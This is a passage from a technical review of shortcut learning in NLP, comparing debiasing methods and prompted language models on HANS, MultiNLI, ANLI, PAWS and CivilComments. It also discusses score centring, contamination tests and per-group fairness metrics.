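They advise averaging only over valid benchmarks. Group DRO had the best average over all benchmarks, while resampling had the best average over the valid ones and beat Group DRO on six of nine test datasets. Two of those six wins were by less than 0.2 points, and if each comparison were a coin flip, resampling would win six or more about a quarter of the time. The case for discarding MultiNLI is therefore unproven, but the study gives good reason not to expect a ranking from one benchmark to hold on another.

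### A reversal between toxicity and inference

In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found such a reversal between CivilComments and HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. They trained BERT with several methods, using the shortcut features that their automatic search had found. In *product-of-experts* training (PoE), a small model receives only the shortcut features, and the main model learns mainly from what the small model fails to predict. A variant, PoE-IPW-Group, also gives more weight to rare combinations of feature and label. DFR-FT retrains the whole network on balanced groups, whereas DFR refits only the last layer. LEACE erases the shortcut features from the model's internal representation.

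| Method | HANS | MultiNLI, worst negation group | CivilComments, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| DFR | – | 37.9% | 71.8% |
| DFR-FT | 56.8% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 73.9% | 67.1% |
| PoE | 63.8% | 71.3% | 66.0% |
| PoE-IPW-Group | 65.0% | 73.2% | 64.7% |
| LEACE | 57.3% | 35.2% | 65.4% |

DFR leads on CivilComments by almost five points, but on natural language inference it lowers average accuracy with no compensating gain. With the penalty from the original DFR paper, it scored 51.3% on HANS, a point below ERM. PoE-IPW-Group has the best HANS score and the lowest CivilComments score of any method except ERM. Five methods other than ERM have scores on both tests, and seven of the ten pairs they form are in the opposite order on the two tests. Some of the differences are within the variation between training runs, but the reversal for DFR is far too large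 to be explained by that variation.

Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the inference shortcuts are syntactic patterns spread over three labels, which refitting the last layer can't correct, while the identity shortcuts are concentrated in the toxic class. Label balance is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Refitting the last layer on groups of equal size also balances the labels, which helps on CivilComments however the groups are defined but can't help on MultiNLI.

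SubpopBench contains a test of this explanation. One of its methods, CRT, refits the last layer on class-balanced data without group labels, so it uses no information about identities. It gained 4.6 points over ERM on CivilComments and lost one point on MultiNLI, which is the same reversal on a smaller scale.

The choice of groups probably also contributes. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran DFR with groups based on the ten words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, it reached 64.8% on CivilComments. It achieved a little under half of its full gain over ERM, although the score varied by almost seven points between runs.

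### Testing a method on the feature it was trained on

SCER ranks first on the negation groups but third on HANS. Its training used the same four-word negation indicator that defines the test groups. A model could learn to ignore "never" and "nothing", still treat "didn't" as a sign of contradiction, and do well on the negation groups.

The same problem affects Group DRO, whose gains on the negation groups did not carry over to the word-overlap groups of Paranjape and colleagues.

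HANS avoids this problem for SCER, but only partly for PoE. HANS tests the word-overlap shortcut, and three of the features PoE trained on measure word overlap, whereas SCER was given only negation. PoE's advantage on HANS may therefore reflect which features each method was given as much as how well the method works. HANS is still the stricter test because its sentences come from templates that none of the models saw in training.

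The ranking of pretrained models also reverses between benchmarks. Under ERM, RoBERTa beats BERT by 22 points on HANS and by 9 on the negation groups, but its WGA on CivilComments is 3.3 points lower. Yang and colleagues also found RoBERTa three to five points behind BERT on CivilComments. Ravuru and Srivastava suspect that stronger pretraining makes a model learn the identity shortcut more strongly. WGA alone can't confirm this, because RoBERTa's WGA could also be lower if it simply missed more toxic comments.

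One of Ravuru and Srivastava's comparisons on CivilComments shows that a method can lower its WGA by reducing false alarms on harmless comments that mention identities. They trained PoE once with the features from their automatic search, most of which contain identity words, and once with the insults. The version with identity features was more accurate on all eight cells of harmless comments but less accurate on all eight cells of toxic ones, and its WGA was 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the version with insults. They interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identities and toxicity. A general tendency to label fewer comments toxic would produce the same pattern. Comments that mention no identity would help to distinguish these explanations, but the sixteen cells exclude them.

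## Prompted language models on the same datasets

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from the dataset's own training examples, but a large language model can attempt the task without them. In *zero-shot* prompting, researchers give the model an instruction such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" with the two sentences, and record its answer. *Few-shot* prompting adds a few solved examples, and *chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to reason before it answers. None of these methods changes the model's parameters.

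If a model wasn't trained on a dataset, its wrong answers can't be attributed to a known correlation in that dataset. Negation correlates with contradiction in MultiNLI's training data, for example, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model was trained on that data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), which studies models that link sentence structure to subject matter, calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative for this reason.

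Other explanations for a model's score also become more likely with prompting. MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP have been online for years, so a model may have seen the test items during pre-training. Prompted models also tend to favour one answer regardless of the input. A model that always answers "entailment" gets the same score on HANS as one that relies on word overlap.

### Overlap and negation cues

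Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models on 3,000 MultiNLI pairs and on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. The models are now old, but the results show how hard it is to distinguish reliance on a shortcut from a habit of favoring one answer. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Constituent, entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
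|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 81.3% | 97.7% | 77.9% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 53.9% | 96.2% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3% | 99.0% | 42.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models consistently favour "entailment" on HANS, but only LLaMA2 did so on the lexical-overlap pairs. The other three models did better on the non-entailed pairs than on the entailed ones. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT trained on MultiNLI got only 9.5% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right.

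Some of the differences in the table come from the models' tendencies to favor one answer. On the balanced MultiNLI sample, Mistral answered "neutral" too often and LLaMA2 answered "entailment" too often. In HANS, "neutral" counts as non-entailment, so Mistral's tendency raises its accuracy on non-entailed pairs and lowers it on entailed ones. Subtracting the rate of "entailment" answers on non-entailed pairs from the rate on entailed pairs corrects for this, and a model that ignores the sentences scores zero. On the constituent pairs, GPT-4 scores 77 points, Mistral 25 and LLaMA2 −3. LLaMA2 therefore does not distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs here, although its accuracy on the entailed ones is 95.9%.

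To test negation, Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant statement, such as "and green is not red", to every MultiNLI hypothesis. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. But it also fell to 67.4% when they added repeated phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", so irrelevant text may account for more than half of the drop. A careful reader might also answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention colours.

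The change in GPT-4's answers is better evidence, since it answered "contradiction" more often after negation was added. LLaMA2-13B did too, although its accuracy hardly changed (54.3% before and 54.6% after). The extra "contradiction" answers may have offset its tendency to answer "entailment", in which case accuracy alone would not show the effect of negation.

Yuan and colleagues also compared QQP with PAWS. GPT-4's score fell from 73.7% on QQP to 64.2% on PAWS, and Gemini-Pro's fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. Five of the eight models scored between 49.5% and 52.0% on PAWS, close to what a model would get by giving the same answer to every pair in a balanced set. These five answered "duplicate" more often on PAWS than on QQP, which is consistent with either a default answer or reliance on word overlap.

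*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that prompted models usually did better on metaphor inference pairs with more overlap. This isn't enough to show that they relied on overlap, because average accuracy over entailed and non-entailed pairs would also be higher if the high-overlap pairs were easier.

### Removing words from MultiNLI

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on MultiNLI and ANLI (Adversarial NLI) with information missing from the text. For example, they deleted all nouns, kept only nouns and verbs, shuffled the words or removed the premise. ANLI's annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, which left fewer cues for a classifier to use.

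Intact accuracy differs between models and datasets, so they report the share of above-chance performance that remains:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\mathrm{pert}}-c}{s_{\mathrm{clean}}-c}$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{pert}}$ are the scores on the intact and altered texts, and $c$ is chance accuracy, one third for three labels. $R$ is 100 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it falls to chance. OLMo 3 32B, a model with public training data, scored 90.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and lost 17.5 points without nouns, leaving 73.3%. Its $R$ is therefore

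$$100\cdot\frac{73.3-33.3}{90.8-33.3} = 100\cdot\frac{40.0}{57.5} \approx 70$$

These scores are *centred accuracies*, which correct for a model's tendency to favour some answers regardless of the item. For each kind of alteration, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis averaged the model's score for each answer over all items, then subtracted that average from the answer's score on each item before picking the highest. This correction doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose a model gives one pair log-probabilities of −1.3 for "entailment", −0.5 for "neutral" and −2.2 for "contradiction". The raw answer is "neutral". If the averages over all pairs are −2.0, −0.3 and −2.4, the centred scores are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.2, and the answer becomes "entailment".

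Centring can change $R$ substantially. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MultiNLI pairs when their nouns were removed. Its raw accuracy fell from 67.2% to 35.3%, which would give an $R$ of about 6, but centred accuracy gives 47. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, centring raises $R$ from 22 to 49. Much of the information the models needed was still available to them, but a strong bias towards one answer hid this in the raw accuracy.

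The table gives $R$ without nouns. The ANLI column is an average over the dataset's three rounds of collection.

| System | Score used | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | raw | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | centred | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | centred | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | centred | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | centred | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | centred | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | centred | 47 | 25 |
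| Mistral Large 3 | raw | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | raw | 43 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. On MultiNLI, fine-tuned RoBERTa keeps the most (72%) and Mistral Large 3 the least (36%). Mistral's answer scores were unavailable, so an answer habit may have lowered its figure. The prompted models with centred scores keep 47% to 70% on MultiNLI. Size makes little difference, since the two OLMo models are within two points of each other on this dataset.

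Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly the same share on both datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say that every other system kept at least twice as much on MultiNLI, but their figures give ratios below two for Mistral (36 and 23) and Muse Glimmer (47 and 25). They tested Grok on only 400 items per task and used raw accuracy. The standard error of its MultiNLI share is roughly 6 points from sampling alone, and one model can't establish whether reasoning removes the difference between the datasets.

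### Memorised items or surviving cues

MultiNLI is older and more widely copied than ANLI, so memorisation could explain why models cope better with damaged MultiNLI items. In one of several tests for memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model supplied the right word for 56.3% of MultiNLI items, but often by copying it from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model succeeded on 29.0% of MultiNLI items and on 27% to 34% of items in the three ANLI rounds.

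They also measured the probability that models assigned to the least likely tokens in each item. This probability tends to be higher for text a model has seen in training. For OLMo 3 32B, it was highest on the first two ANLI rounds. Those rounds use Wikipedia passages, so the model may have seen the passages in training without having seen the test items.

OLMo's training data is public, so it could be searched directly for 13-word sequences from the datasets. The search found 21% of MultiNLI premises, compared with 72% and 71% of premises in the first two ANLI rounds. It found only 1% to 4% of long hypotheses. Models therefore kept less of their performance on ANLI, even though more of its premises appeared in the training data. Within each dataset, models also did no better on items whose premises were found. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed differences with a 95% interval that excluded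 zero, where chance alone would produce about four, and those seven went in both directions.

Finding a premise in the training data is weak evidence of contamination, because the premise appears there without the hypothesis or the label. The search also covered the training data of OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and would have missed reformatted copies. It found too few long hypotheses to test whether seeing them in training helps the model.

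Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested the other explanation, that cues had survived, by using a hypothesis-only classifier to split the items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) had split the items of 19 benchmarks in the same way, with classifiers based on words and word pairs, and compared how 44 language models did on them. Some models did better on the easy items, but the pattern was inconsistent, and Pacchiardi and colleagues called their findings inconclusive.

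Talman and Chatzikyriakidis added a test of which words matter. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy MultiNLI items than on hard ones when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs were kept, the two OLMo models and Qwen lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. That alteration removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never".

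The hosted models did not show this pattern on MultiNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage for easy items only when the premise was removed, and Mistral and Grok showed none. The hosted models' training data are unknown, so they may have memorised MultiNLI.

To rule it out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which they did not test, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For 168 items, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For another 148, the models had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. The next table gives $R$ for the two styles.

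| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MultiNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
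| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items when nouns were removed, but all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs kept less. No model could have memorised these items, so memorisation isn't needed to explain how well models perform on damaged MultiNLI text.

The evidence that the models misuse cues is weaker, because a good reader would also depend on function words. In an invented example, the premise is "The council approved the plan" and the hypothesis is "The council did not approve the plan". A reader can still see the contradiction without the nouns, by comparing "approved" with "did not approve". With only nouns and verbs, the hypothesis becomes "council did approve plan", which follows from the premise. A model that makes the inference properly would therefore detect the contradiction when the nouns are removed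 but miss it when only nouns and verbs remain. Contradictions without cue words have to express the conflict in other words, often nouns and verbs, so we would expect the opposite pattern for them.

The sample is also small. Most items had a single annotator, none of the fourteen volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same items and any accidental difference between the two sets would affect all of them. The models scored 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items, so they can make the inference when the usual cues are missing.

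### Knowledge in place of evidence

Without the premise, a model has nothing to compare the hypothesis with, but OLMo 3 32B still kept 39% of its above-chance score on MultiNLI. Its accuracy was about 56%, as high as that of the 2018 hypothesis-only classifiers, which were trained on MultiNLI. But three of the six models with centred scores kept a larger share on ANLI than on MultiNLI, including GPT-4o, which kept 37% on ANLI and 26% on MultiNLI. Since ANLI was designed to contain fewer cues, some of these answers probably came from knowledge of the facts.

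On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, a classifier trained on the yes-or-no questions alone did no better than the majority baseline. Five of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC without any evidence, which shows how much a model's own knowledge can contribute to its score.

The same problem affects claim-only tests on FEVER. Schuster and colleagues could check whether prior knowledge affected their results by training a small network from random word vectors, but nobody can remove what a large language model learned in pre-training. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to verify claims from its own knowledge. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and gave a verdict on the rest. A claim-only score for such a model combines the effects of knowledge,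 cues in the wording and a tendency to decline to give a verdict.

Symmetric FEVER handles the first two better, because a model that ignores the evidence gains nothing from memory or wording. A model that always answers SUPPORTS also scores 50%, so results for the two verdicts need to be reported separately. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a newer version in which GPT-4 writes the additional claims and evidence. New pairs like these would also reduce the risk that models have already seen the test.

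### Shortcuts from examples and fine-tuning

Few-shot prompts include solved examples, which act as a small training set and can greatly change a model's answers. When Yuan and colleagues added three examples from MultiNLI, LLaMA2-70B's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, and ChatGLM3-6B answered "entailment" to every HANS pair. The researchers suggest that models pick up biases from the examples.

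The MultiNLI scores show that the two models failed in different ways. ChatGLM3 scored 35.6%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. LLaMA2-70B stayed at 58%, so it can't have answered "entailment" to everything, and its new tendency to give that answer was at least partly specific to pairs like those in HANS. The three examples probably triggered an association between overlap and label that the model already had, since three are too few to establish one.

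Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 94% on the non-entailed constituent pairs but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

Fine-tuning a large model gives it a known training set again. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on a small part of MultiNLI.

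| Model | Training | MultiNLI matched | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | plain | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CPS | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | plain | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

With plain training, both models were less accurate on the non-entailed pairs than RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model from 2019, which got 56.2% right in Joshi, Pan and He's experiments. The small training set may be one reason, since pairs that conflict with the overlap shortcut are rare even in the full MultiNLI training set.

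CPS (Contrastive Prior Steering) uses written descriptions to supply some of the missing information. Training lowers the loss on each example, both alone and with a description of the right principle added, and slightly raises the loss when the added description states a misleading rule. CPS raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by 8 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen, but both models still got about half of them wrong.

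Gao and colleagues also used CPS on comments about gender from the CivilComments release. Llama's F1 score rose from 0.591 to 0.773 for toxic comments and from 0.931 to 0.955 for harmless ones. These scores average over four gender groups, so they don't show whether any group remained worse off. Better recognition of toxic comments could explain most of the gain. A ten-word description based on insults and attacks worked nearly as well as a long one with a warning against relying on gender words (mean F1 of 0.852 versus 0.864).

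A large model can also rely on a shortcut before any fine-tuning. Matton and colleagues asked six open models whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, after inserting a user's opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". In the test set, the opinions were mostly wrong. Models fine-tuned on data where the opinions were mostly right had a mean AUC of 0.077. Models without fine-tuning did almost as badly, with a mean AUC of 0.113, which means they ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only about a tenth of the time.

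A second task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. AUC was 0.378 after fine-tuning and 0.762 without it, so the training data caused most of the harm to performance on this task.

### Group measures without a training set

Recent per-group results for prompted toxicity classifiers mostly come from datasets other than CivilComments. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that most models had their highest accuracy on content about women and much lower accuracy on content about Jewish and Latino people. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% across target groups. These accuracies don't separate false alarms from missed toxic comments, so they are weak evidence of an identity shortcut.

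Comparing groups with the same label still works for a prompted model. If the model labels harmless comments toxic more often when they mention Muslims, the difference needs an explanation whatever the model was trained on. AUC-based measures such as BPSN AUC suit prompted models better than WGA because they don't depend on a threshold. Centring would be a mistake on CivilComments because it pushes the answers towards equal numbers of each label, when about nine in ten comments are non-toxic.

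WGA requires more caution when interpreting prompted models. The dataset's training data determines which examples count as conflicting, but a prompted model may have learned a different association or none. Its worst group may simply be the one whose correct label it rarely chooses. There is also no training distribution for weighting the groups in an average.

Cost is also a practical obstacle, because it limits how many examples can be run through hosted models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested most of the hosted models on 2,000 MultiNLI pairs. A sample of that size contains only about 15 entailed pairs with one of the four usual negation words, so at an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for that group would be 10 points. Samples from CivilComments have the same problem. Surana's test set of 20,000 comments includes 146 about Black people, so a sample of 2,000 would have about 15,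 most of them harmless.

Counterfactual edits avoid both problems, because they need no training data and researchers can edit as many texts as they like. The flip rate means the same thing for a prompted model, and so does the probability shift if the model returns probabilities. The benchmark for how large a shift the training data would justify no longer applies, because it depends on an odds ratio that nobody outside the developer can calculate.
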